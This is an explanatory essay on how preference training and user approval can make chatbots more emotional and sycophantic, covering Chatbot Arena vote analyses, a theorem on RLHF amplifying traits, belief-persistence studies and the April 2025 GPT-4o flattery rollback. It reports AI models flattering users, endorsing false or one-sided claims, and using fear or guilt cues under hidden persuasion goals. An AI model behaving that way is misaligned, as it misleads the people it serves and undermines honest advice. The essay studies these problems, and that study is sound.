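# Emotionally Tuned AI Text and the Stability of the Beliefs It Forms

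## The question and the terms it uses

Emotionally tuned AI text is text from a language model whose training, design or instructions make it more likely to stir a reader's feelings. A language model is the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Companies train these models partly on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, so if people tend to pick the warmer answer, the models' answers will become warmer. The question is how emotionally tuned text affects readers, particularly what they believe.

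In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot whether her town should lower the speed limit on residential streets. One version replies, "The next town tried this for a year. Serious crashes fell by a third, and most trips took about a minute longer." Another version replies, "What a caring thing to be thinking about. Picture a child running after a ball on your own street. The next town tried this for a year, and serious crashes fell by a third. Think of the families who never got that phone call! Most trips took about a minute longer." Both replies give the same facts about the trial. Why would a company release the chatbot that writes the more emotional reply? Does that reply convince the woman more, and does it make her less likely to change her mind if the trial's figures turn out to be wrong?

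### Three separate claims

The worry about such text joins three claims:

1. Training rewards emotionally compelling text, so models come to write more of it.
2. Such text changes beliefs more than plain text with the same content does.
3. Beliefs that people form this way resist later correction.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. Raters might pick warm answers because they are pleasant to read, in which case training would make chatbots' writing more emotional without changing anyone's opinions. Emotional text might be very persuasive even if training never favoured it, since a campaign manager can ask a model for a stirring speech. And emotion might make a belief harder to correct without making people more likely to adopt it. For example, both replies could move the woman by ten points on a scale, with only the stirring reply's effect surviving a correction.

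There is already some evidence that more emotional pressure doesn't always make a text more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question. In some conversations the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In others they gave it only the goal. On public policy topics, 30.3% of the replies contained at least one cue with the explicit instruction, against 8.8% without it, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs. The explicit instruction did make a difference on some measures in the finance and health experiments, so the policy result is not a general rule, but it is reason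 enough to test each claim separately.

### How companies train a chatbot

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model contains a lot of information but converses badly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a model at this stage continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly names George W. Bush, then adds stray facts, including an amendment to a convention on plant varieties. After pretraining, developers show the model many questions paired with good answers until it reliably answers instead of rambling.

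Next, people compare different answers to the same question and mark which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score and usually starts as a copy of the chatbot's own model. The chatbot then writes answers to many practice questions, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call this sequence reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is the best-known form of preference training, which adjusts a model to produce the kind of answer that people (or a model standing in for them) chose in comparisons.

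Lambert attributes much of a chatbot's manner to this stage. He gives two possible answers to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. The warm one first acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then recommends much the same thing. A rater who prefers the warm answer favours its tone along with its advice, and the reward model cannot reliably identify which of the two led to the choice.

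Emotion can matter in this process even if nobody mentions it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that light optimisation makes a trait more common whenever answers with the trait score higher, on average, than answers without it. They study agreement with users' false beliefs, but the proof covers any measurable trait, so it would cover warmth too. Under heavier optimisation, the averages can fail to predict the result because a few answers with extremely high scores begin to dominate. Optimisation amplifies a bias already in the scores rather than creating one, so it favours accuracy if raters reliably reward accuracy.

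Users' approval can also shape a chatbot, both in training and when the company decides which version to release. OpenAI describes this process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a GPT-4o update it had just withdrawn for flattering users and fuelling their anger. In training, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Staff then test the new version before a small number of users try it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real customers. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

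Preference training is easy to confuse with engagement optimisation, which means choosing or training a system by how much people use it, for example by daily return rate or session length. The two differ because how highly people rate answers may not match how much they use a system. Someone can love an answer but not reopen the app for a week, or return every night to a chatbot whose answers they would rate as mediocre.

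### What "tuned to elicit emotion" can mean

A developer may target emotion deliberately. For the study *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward for empathy. A company that wants customers to grow attached to its product could also target emotion, using a different reward.

An AI system's emotional tone may also be a by-product of the company rewarding it for winning users' approval. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) described this worry early on, calling it "social reward hacking". The system uses social cues to shape what a user wants, in ways that earn it longer conversations or better ratings but harm the user's long-term well-being. The paper suggests that this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it.

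Emotion may also come from an instruction, without further training. Whoever deploys a model can give it standing instructions for every conversation, so a political group could tell a model to sound outraged while a bank tells the same model to sound calm. Users now have some control over tone too. Engadget reported that OpenAI added a warmth setting to ChatGPT in December 2025. The options are More, Default and Less, and OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes them as changing the style of the answers but not the capabilities.

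The conclusions an experiment supports depend on which of these it tests. If researchers instruct a model to write movingly and readers change their minds, that is evidence about the effect of moving text, but not evidence that ordinary training produces such text. Even the 8.8% figure from Akbulut and colleagues comes from a model with a hidden goal of changing someone's mind, which is not how most people encounter a chatbot. To show that training produces moving text as a by-product, researchers need to compare models before and after training, or models trained under different rewards.

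### Tone, feeling, agreement and manipulation

Emotional tone is how much feeling the wording of a text expresses, whatever the text claims. Affective response is the feeling the text produces in its reader. A hospital letter that gives a biopsy result in two flat sentences has almost no emotional tone but may upset its reader badly. A gushing sales email has a strong emotional tone but produces little feeling in most people.

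*LitArc-Bench* (2026) describes EmoBank, a collection of 10,000 English sentences with separate ratings for the emotion the writer expresses and the emotion the sentence evokes in a reader. But most collections of this kind try to capture only the emotion the author expresses, according to *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026). Software trained on those collections to score the "emotion" in a chatbot's answers therefore measures tone, and researchers have to ask readers to find out what they felt.

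Agreement means endorsing what the user says or implies, and it may be the right response. Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising the user when the facts warrant correction or qualification. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether a model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how highly it rates the position, the work or the person. For example, a model can call an essay brilliant and still reject its conclusion. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also treats agreement and praise as distinct behaviours that should be measured separately.

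Warmth and sycophancy can occur separately. Suppose a man writes that he feels fine and plans to stop taking his blood pressure tablets. A warm reply can still disagree with him: "I'm so glad you're feeling well, and I understand being sick of pills, but the tablets may be keeping your pressure down, so please talk to your doctor first." The reply "Correct. Discontinue them" is cold and sycophantic.

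Shi and colleagues have some evidence that training can make a model warmer without making it more sycophantic. When they trained three small models to answer warmly on material close to the test questions, the share of non-sycophantic answers stayed the same in two models and rose slightly in the third. This evidence is limited because only about 4 to 6% of the models' answers were non-sycophantic before this training, which left little room for the share to fall.

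Other replies reinforce a feeling without asserting anything false. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) calls this affective sycophancy. In its example, a user is furious with a colleague, and the chatbot replies that the user is right to be that angry and that anyone would feel the same. The reply gets no fact wrong, but it endorses the judgement that the anger fits the offence, so reinforcing a feeling and supporting a belief are less distinct than the term suggests.

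Persuasion, in the broad sense, is a change in someone's belief or attitude caused by a message or conversation. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness, so that they cannot weigh the reasons. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, while Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The broad sense is useful because evidence that a text persuaded someone usually comes before evidence of whether it did so fairly.

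Emotional text can be manipulative, but it need not be manipulative or false. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes that emotional framing can sway a judgement apart from the merits of an argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists heightening someone's fear to change their mind among tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation. But the stirring reply about the speed limit contains every fact in the plain one, and the picture of the child arguably helps the woman grasp what a serious crash is. If the chatbot knew that she had lost a son on the road and brought him up to win her vote, it would be exploiting a weakness, even without lying. Most real cases lie somewhere between these two, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) acknowledges that the distinction is hard to sustain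 in practice because many interactions mix rational and manipulative elements.

### Measuring a change of belief

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed the usual experimental design in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned each person to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, for the control group, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards everyone rated the proposal again. The AI's effect is the difference between its group's final ratings and the control group's. The control group lets researchers separate the effect of the conversation from the changes that normally occur when people answer the same question twice. Simon compares a ten-point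 shift to going from mildly opposed to beer to lukewarm about it.

To measure the effect of emotional tone, an experiment also needs a group that reads a plain text with the same facts. In an invented example, people who read nothing about the speed limit rate the proposal at 40, readers of the plain reply rate it at 50, and readers of the stirring reply rate it at 54. The stirring reply raises the rating by 14 points, but only 4 of them come from its tone. Without the plain group, researchers could measure the 14-point effect but couldn't tell how much of it came from tone.

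Some studies report how many points people moved on the scale, but Akbulut and colleagues counted how many people crossed its midpoint towards the model's side. By that count, someone who goes from 49 to 51 has flipped but someone who goes from 10 to 45 has not, so the two kinds of result are hard to compare.

Persistence is how much of a belief change remains after a delay when nobody argues against it. A rating taken straight after a conversation can't measure this, so researchers contact the same people again. When Hackenburg and colleagues did this five to ten months later with 2,782 participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size.

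Resistance to correction is how much of a belief change remains after the person receives a credible correction. Observing how long a belief lasts does not measure this, since a belief may last for years only because nobody mentions the error, then collapse as soon as somebody does. Another may survive a correction but fade by itself within weeks. Psychologists have distinguished persistence from resistance for decades. Petty, Siev and Briñol (2023), in *Attitude Strength*, count both as parts of an attitude's durability, and Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) argue that "attitude strength" is only an umbrella term for outcomes with different causes. Belief stability is a similar umbrella term, covering persistence and resistance to correction. Haugtvedt, Schumann and colleagues (1994) compared ways of varying a repeated advertisement and found attitudes that seemed equally extreme, persistent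 and confidently held but differed in how well they resisted a later message attacking them.

In seven studies with more than 20,000 people, Rocklage and Luttrell (2021), in *Attitudes Based on Feelings*, found that the more emotional an opinion was, the less it changed over time. This result is about persistence, and it would take another experiment to test whether such opinions also stand up better to correction.

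In that experiment, some readers of each reply would learn that the next town had miscounted and that crashes never fell. Suppose the plain group then drops from 50 to 42 and the stirring group from 54 to 47, compared with 40 for people who read neither reply. The plain group keeps 2 of the 10 points it gained and the stirring group keeps 7 of 14, so the stirring text has produced the more resistant belief. If the stirring group had dropped to 43 instead, it would still be above the plain group, but only because it had risen more at first, since both groups would keep about a fifth of their gain. Researchers therefore have to compare the share of the gain that remains as well as the number of points.

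Some of the belief that survives a correction may also be reasonable. A reader who thought about children on her street for the first time has a reason to favour the lower limit even though the crashes were miscounted. The surviving belief is more troubling when it still rests on the crash figures, as in the continued influence effect, where people remember and accept a correction but still reason from the corrected information.

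## What people reward when they compare chatbot answers

Preference training makes chatbots more emotional only if raters tend to pick the more emotional answers, for whatever reason. Much of the public evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a question, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one, for a tie, or against both. The site ranks models by these votes, which gives developers a reason to care what wins them.

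### Cheerful answers win more votes

In April 2025 Arena, the organisation behind the website, published an analysis of tone and votes. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to give the chatbot's side of each conversation one of five labels, from very negative to very positive. The model was told to ignore the user's messages and how happy or sad the subject was, and to judge only the chatbot's style, wording and emotional expression. "Very positive" covered extremely enthusiastic, encouraging or cheerful replies, "neutral" covered calm and factual ones, and "very negative" covered angry or sarcastic ones. The labels therefore record the emotional tone of the replies, and the voters were not asked what they felt.

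Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and then reward it for complying.

Arena also fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much features including tone, emoji, length and formatting change the odds of winning. It used the part of a model's success that these features didn't explain as a measure of the model's underlying quality. When models were ranked by that measure, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose. When Arena kept only emoji and tone as features, a positive tone was still associated with more wins.

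The Llama that Meta released to the public differed from the experimental version on the voting site. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, gave the public version the same prompts and had an AI judge compare the two sets of answers. The experimental version was more enthusiastic in almost every pair, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 means always and −1 means never. It was also much wordier and used far more bold text, so any of these traits could have attracted votes.

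Arena's data have the same problem, and its analysts warn that the results are observational. Cheerful answers may also be better in other ways. Refusals could distort the comparison too, because they probably sound flat or mildly negative, and voters dislike them whatever their tone. In a sample of 10,000 Arena conversations, Findeis and colleagues found that when one answer was more of a refusal than the other, it won only about one time in eight.

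The size of the preference also depends on who is choosing. Findeis and colleagues ran the same analysis on MultiPref, where hired annotators compare answers, and on PRISM, where people from many countries discuss controversial subjects. When one answer was noticeably more enthusiastic, people chose it about 59% of the time on Arena, 73% in MultiPref and 56% in PRISM. For empathy, the figures were about 54%, 73% and 64%. In all three datasets, the more factually correct answer did better than the more enthusiastic one.

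### Separating tone from everything else

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, tried to isolate the effect of tone on 128,317 Arena votes. They had one AI model label the tone of each answer and another score its accuracy from 0 to 10. They then estimated how much voters valued each feature with the others held fixed, including length, formatting and which model wrote the answer. Voters barely favored a positive tone. Of two otherwise identical answers, the positive one would win about 51% of the time. By comparison, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 60% of the time, and an answer scoring 7 for accuracy would beat one scoring 3 about 73% of the time.

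This is the best available check on the 64% figure, and it suggests that most of the raw advantage comes from things that accompany a cheerful tone, though some effect remains. Fradkin and colleagues used a single label for all positive answers, so the average could hide a stronger preference for very enthusiastic ones. But other data also point to a small effect. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports slightly more joy and love in the answers people chose and slightly more anger in the ones they rejected, but sentiment by itself had only a limited influence.

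Some evidence even suggests that people prefer chatbots to sound less human. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measured human-like tone by using the language model GPT-2 to estimate how likely a text was to follow "he said" or "she said" rather than "it said". "Hello!" scores high on this measure and computer code scores low. Across more than 400,000 examples from five preference and usage datasets, the preferred answers were less human-like on average. They were also less warm on a similar measure, which compared speakers such as a friend or mentor with speakers such as a stranger or dictator.

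The differences were small. Preferred answers were about 4% less human-like in PRISM, where the gap was largest. Greetings were a possible exception, since people seemed to prefer "Hi! How can I help you?" to "State your query", but that difference was not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues also trained a model to sound less human and had people compare its answers with the original model's. The new model received 40% of the majority choices and the original 36%, a difference too small to show which one people preferred. Some participants found the original friendly and engaging, while others called it "too friendly" or objected to a machine pretending to care.

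This result doesn't contradict Arena's, because an answer can be enthusiastic without sounding like a person with feelings. "This is a fantastic recipe, and here's how to make it even better" is cheerful, but "I can imagine how comforting that soup must be" implies an experience the chatbot can't have. People may like the enthusiasm but dislike the pretence. Still, the preferred answers in these five datasets weren't warmer, though they should have been if raters wanted emotional warmth in general.

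### How training amplifies a small preference

A small preference can have a large effect once a developer optimises for it. The usual way of turning choices into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a reward r and assumes that an answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A win rate of P implies a reward gap of ln(P / (1 − P)). A reward model learns the rewards that best fit people's choices.

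The developer then wants high-reward answers to become more common without the chatbot changing beyond recognition. Shapira and colleagues analyse the standard version of this goal, which maximises the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the base policy. The base policy is the set of probabilities with which the model writes each possible answer before this training. The ideal solution is a tilted policy that multiplies each of those probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

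new probability = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β is the optimisation pressure. A higher β means a smaller penalty for moving away from the base policy, so rewards have more influence. Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Now take any trait that can be given a number, such as 1 for a very positive answer and 0 for any other. Its average under the tilted policy is the base policy's average of trait × e^(β × reward), divided by Z. Subtracting the trait's original average gives the theorem:

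change in the trait = Cov(trait, e^(β × reward)) / Z

Cov is the covariance under the base policy, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training therefore makes a trait more common exactly when the trait has a positive covariance with the exponentiated reward. The trait's score must be bounded, as it is for tone, which is scored 0 or 1.

Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are very positive, the rest are neutral and the reward depends on tone alone. Arena's 64% win rate implies a reward gap of ln(0.64/0.36), or 0.575. At β = 1, each very positive answer becomes e^0.575, or 1.78, times as likely relative to a neutral one. The share of very positive answers therefore rises to 0.3 × 1.78 / (0.3 × 1.78 + 0.7), or 43%. The table repeats the calculation at higher pressures and with the 0.04 gap that Fradkin and colleagues estimated for a positive tone by itself.

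| Optimisation pressure | Very positive answers if the gap is 0.575 | Very positive answers if the gap is 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 43% | 31% |
| β = 2 | 58% | 32% |
| β = 5 | 88% | 34% |

A developer can also favour high-reward answers without further training by having the model write several and sending the user the one with the highest reward. If 30% of answers are very positive and the rest are neutral, the user gets a very positive one unless all the candidates are neutral, so with four candidates the share is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The share would be the same with a reward gap of 0.04, because reward in this example depends on tone alone and any lead is enough. In a real system, accuracy and length would usually determine which answer scored highest, and tone would matter mainly when scores were close.

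The theorem is about covariance, so it doesn't matter why cheerful answers earn more. If they win because they are also more thorough, training for thoroughness will still make answers more cheerful. The raw gap is therefore more relevant than it first seems. But the comparison has to be among answers that one model might give to one question, whereas Arena's 64% mostly compares different models. If strong models happen to be cheerful, that raises the win rate but doesn't mean that training a single model would favour cheerful answers. The useful number probably lies between 0.04 and 0.575, and would have to be measured on answers from the model being trained.

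Shapira and colleagues measured this for agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, which matched the theory.

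The formula also implies that training can make a model only so emotional. It multiplies the base model's probabilities, so an answer the base model never writes keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, found a practical version of this limit when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to express a requested amount of emotion. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Requests for a more positive or negative tone changed the output by only about a quarter as much as they should have, and requests for a more excited or calmer tone by about an eighth.

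This seems to have happened because the model's own candidate answers were almost all mild, which left nothing intense to prefer. When Kim and Khalid asked for extreme emotions more often and generated more candidates with more variety, the response to requests for a positive or negative tone rose from 0.26 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect. The response to requests for excitement barely improved on average. They scored everything using only software, but the finding makes it less likely that ordinary preference training turns a mild chatbot into a passionate one. Making a mild chatbot reliably cheerful is easier, since it already produces cheerful answers that training can reinforce.

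### People's taste for agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, studied a different trait, agreeability, in the same kind of data. They had an AI grader read answers to users who had made a claim, judge whether the claim was valid, and rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. They then calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable.

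They used three datasets: Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic had crowdworkers pick the more helpful answer. For Community Alignment, people in five countries compared four answers at a time.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
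| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Overall, people preferred agreeable answers only slightly, and often when agreeing was right. For example, a voter who correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia should prefer the answer that agrees. The exception was invalid moral and interpersonal claims on Arena, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel. Voters clearly favoured answers that took their side on these claims, with a gap of 23.4 points.

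Arena's voting system may be part of the reason. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards lean further towards agreement when the person who asks the question also judges the answers, as happens on Arena. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers were playing the part of a user, and their gap for the same kind of claim was 3.4 points. The datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test the conjecture, but it is a reason to be careful with votes from people who have a stake in the answer.

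The small gaps of 8.6 and 10.6 points are compatible with Arena's 64% win rate for very positive replies because Arena measured tone and the Meta team measured agreement. Arena's classifier would give a positive label to the kind reply that urged a man to keep taking his blood pressure tablets, while the Meta grader would record that it challenged his claim. If voters like kindness but don't mind being corrected, Arena will find a strong preference for positive replies and the Meta team will find a weak one for agreement.

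Part of the contrast also comes from how ties are counted. On Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in the rest. Without the ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time, which is fairly close to 64%. The corresponding figures are 59% for HH-RLHF and 52% for Community Alignment. None of these percentages are adjusted for differences in answer quality.

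Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) tries to separate flattery from quality. It covers about 50,000 decisive votes from people in Britain and the United States who talked to two unnamed models and picked the better one. More effective answers won without being longer or more flattering about 2.5 times as often as less effective answers won while being longer or more flattering. Still, each standard deviation of extra sycophancy multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.33, or by 1.12 after adjusting for how good each model was overall. The adjusted figure for effectiveness was 1.28.

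A company that pools votes about many models without the adjustment that lowered the figure from 1.33 to 1.12 would train a reward model that overestimates how much people like flattery. Even the adjusted preference could noticeably affect a model if training optimizes for it strongly enough, because people rewarded sycophancy almost regardless of whether the answer was useful. Experiments have also found that training models for warmth can make them more sycophantic, so tone and agreement may not stay separate during training.

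### AI judges and user profiles

Companies often have an AI model, rather than a person, compare answers using written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether criteria that sound kind can reward agreement. They sought out 20 values likely to have this effect, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write a grading guide for each. Although nobody mentioned sycophancy to Claude, its guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

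For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a guide that rewarded the value and another with a guide that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately with users 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for the copies trained towards the opposites. This difference of 2.95 percentage points covers all 20 values, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding empathy. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 5.98 points.

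The gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 1.66 after 500. But the researchers had picked the values to produce the effect. When they tried 20 values at random, some made the model more sycophantic and others less. This suggests that training a model on a kind-sounding guide can make it agree too much, particularly if the guide defines kindness as not contradicting people. A guide that calls for gentle correction might not have this effect.

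They found a larger effect that involved no training. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average across 14 models. It rose in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to a match between the profile and the question. The users were invented and the questions were designed to invite agreement, so these figures don't measure how often this happens in everyday use. They show that a chatbot with a memory can become more agreeable without anyone changing its reward.

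### When in training sycophancy appears

If raters' choices were the main source of sycophancy, it should appear or rise sharply during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three openly developed models with a released copy from each training stage. They tested whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and protected users' self-image when giving advice. The last test is the closest of the three to emotional tone because it covers emotional validation.

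Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training began. On the self-image test, the pretrained models scored between 41% and 53%. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples of good answers, they scored between about 75% and 84%. Preference training then raised one model's score by 4 points and slightly lowered the other two. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training increased sycophancy in only four, by an average of 4.2 points.

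Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that earlier studies disagreed about where sycophancy originates because they were measuring two different behaviours. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a line such as "I think the answer is B". All the pretrained models already leaned towards the suggested answer, and they leaned further when the prompt attributed it to a professor. This is to be expected, since internet text contains many cases where the professor is right.

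When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", however, the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, while every later version gave them up more often. In the one family where the researchers could compare all the later stages with the pretrained model, the models gave in most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference training. In another family, they gave in more at each stage. The effect therefore varies between models, and it seems to depend more on the particular examples and methods a developer uses than on the name of the stage.

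Other work finds that preference training has a large effect on sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 more than doubled after DPO. In Yang and colleagues' tests, which included OLMo 3, DPO added only 2 to 4 points. The results probably differ because the tests count different things as sycophancy.

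The cause of the increase is also unclear. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a search for sycophancy in the answer pairs used for OLMo 3's preference training. An AI judge and detectors that read a model's internal activity both found very little, and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs made the trained model only slightly less sycophantic. In many of these pairs, the better answer came from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model, so OLMo 3 may have picked up the large model's agreeable habits along with its competence.

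This complicates the argument about human taste. OLMo 3's preference data came from AI models rather than from people choosing between answers, so its results can't show whether human raters contribute to the problem. Human ratings could still affect a model through supervised fine-tuning, because the example answers it imitates may come from older chatbots that people's ratings have already shaped. A new model could then pick up preferences from years ago. Yang and colleagues do show that a developer who checks only the preference data will miss much of the problem.

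### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the reward itself. When a user has expressed a false belief, the training program subtracts a penalty from every answer that agrees with it. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its level in the base model:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among correcting answers. If m₀ is larger, training already favours correction and the penalty is zero. If the reward depends only on whether an answer agrees, the penalty exactly cancels the reward gap. The corrected policy stays closer to the result of ordinary preference training than any other policy that avoids an increase in agreement, so it should keep most of that training's other benefits.

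Calculating a separate penalty for every question would take too much computation, so the researchers also give a version that uses one penalty for all questions. This prevents agreement from rising on average but may allow it to rise on some questions. They cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward made a system less sycophantic, but they have not tested how useful a chatbot remains under their own version.

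Training a chatbot to be less sycophantic requires testing whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. That is easy when someone gets a sum wrong, but much harder when a user gives a one-sided account of a quarrel and the chatbot replies with sympathy and a few carefully chosen facts. If the test detects only explicit agreement, the chatbot can learn to agree by implication, which would lower the measured sycophancy without helping the user.

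Even a perfect detector would only stop preference training from making the problem worse. In Yang and colleagues' tests, OLMo 3 scored about 60% for abandoning correct answers under pressure before its preference training started, so a penalty that worked as intended could have left the score at that level.

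## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-documented case of users' approval making a real product more emotional. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained the mistake in two posts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

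### How OpenAI chose the update

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They took the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety and tried them on some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that this was controversial at the time because colleagues cared whether a demonstration impressed people and didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI.

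HH still had to go through what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a new version and judge how it behaves. Members of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought something was off. HH praised and validated users in over-the-top language and was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called that decision wrong.

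Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results.

Users began complaining as soon as the update came out. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

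The previous version, which OpenAI called GG internally, dated from late March. OpenAI described its answers as more balanced, but it had a similar fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back any further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. After the rollback, hundreds of millions of people were therefore still using a sycophantic version, though a milder one.

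### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI gave its first explanation within days, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and the model had drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

In its longer post of 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that the ratings had probably added to the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

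An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately could do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one, and three changes each narrow the gap by 0.4. After one change the flattering answer is 0.6 behind, and after two it is 0.2 behind, so training still discourages flattery. After all three it is 0.2 ahead, and training starts to encourage flattery. Optimisation can then turn even a small lead into a large change in behaviour.

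OpenAI tested many of the update's adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial. It also evaluated the combined model, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying how models mirror users and how users come to rely on them emotionally, but that work was not part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

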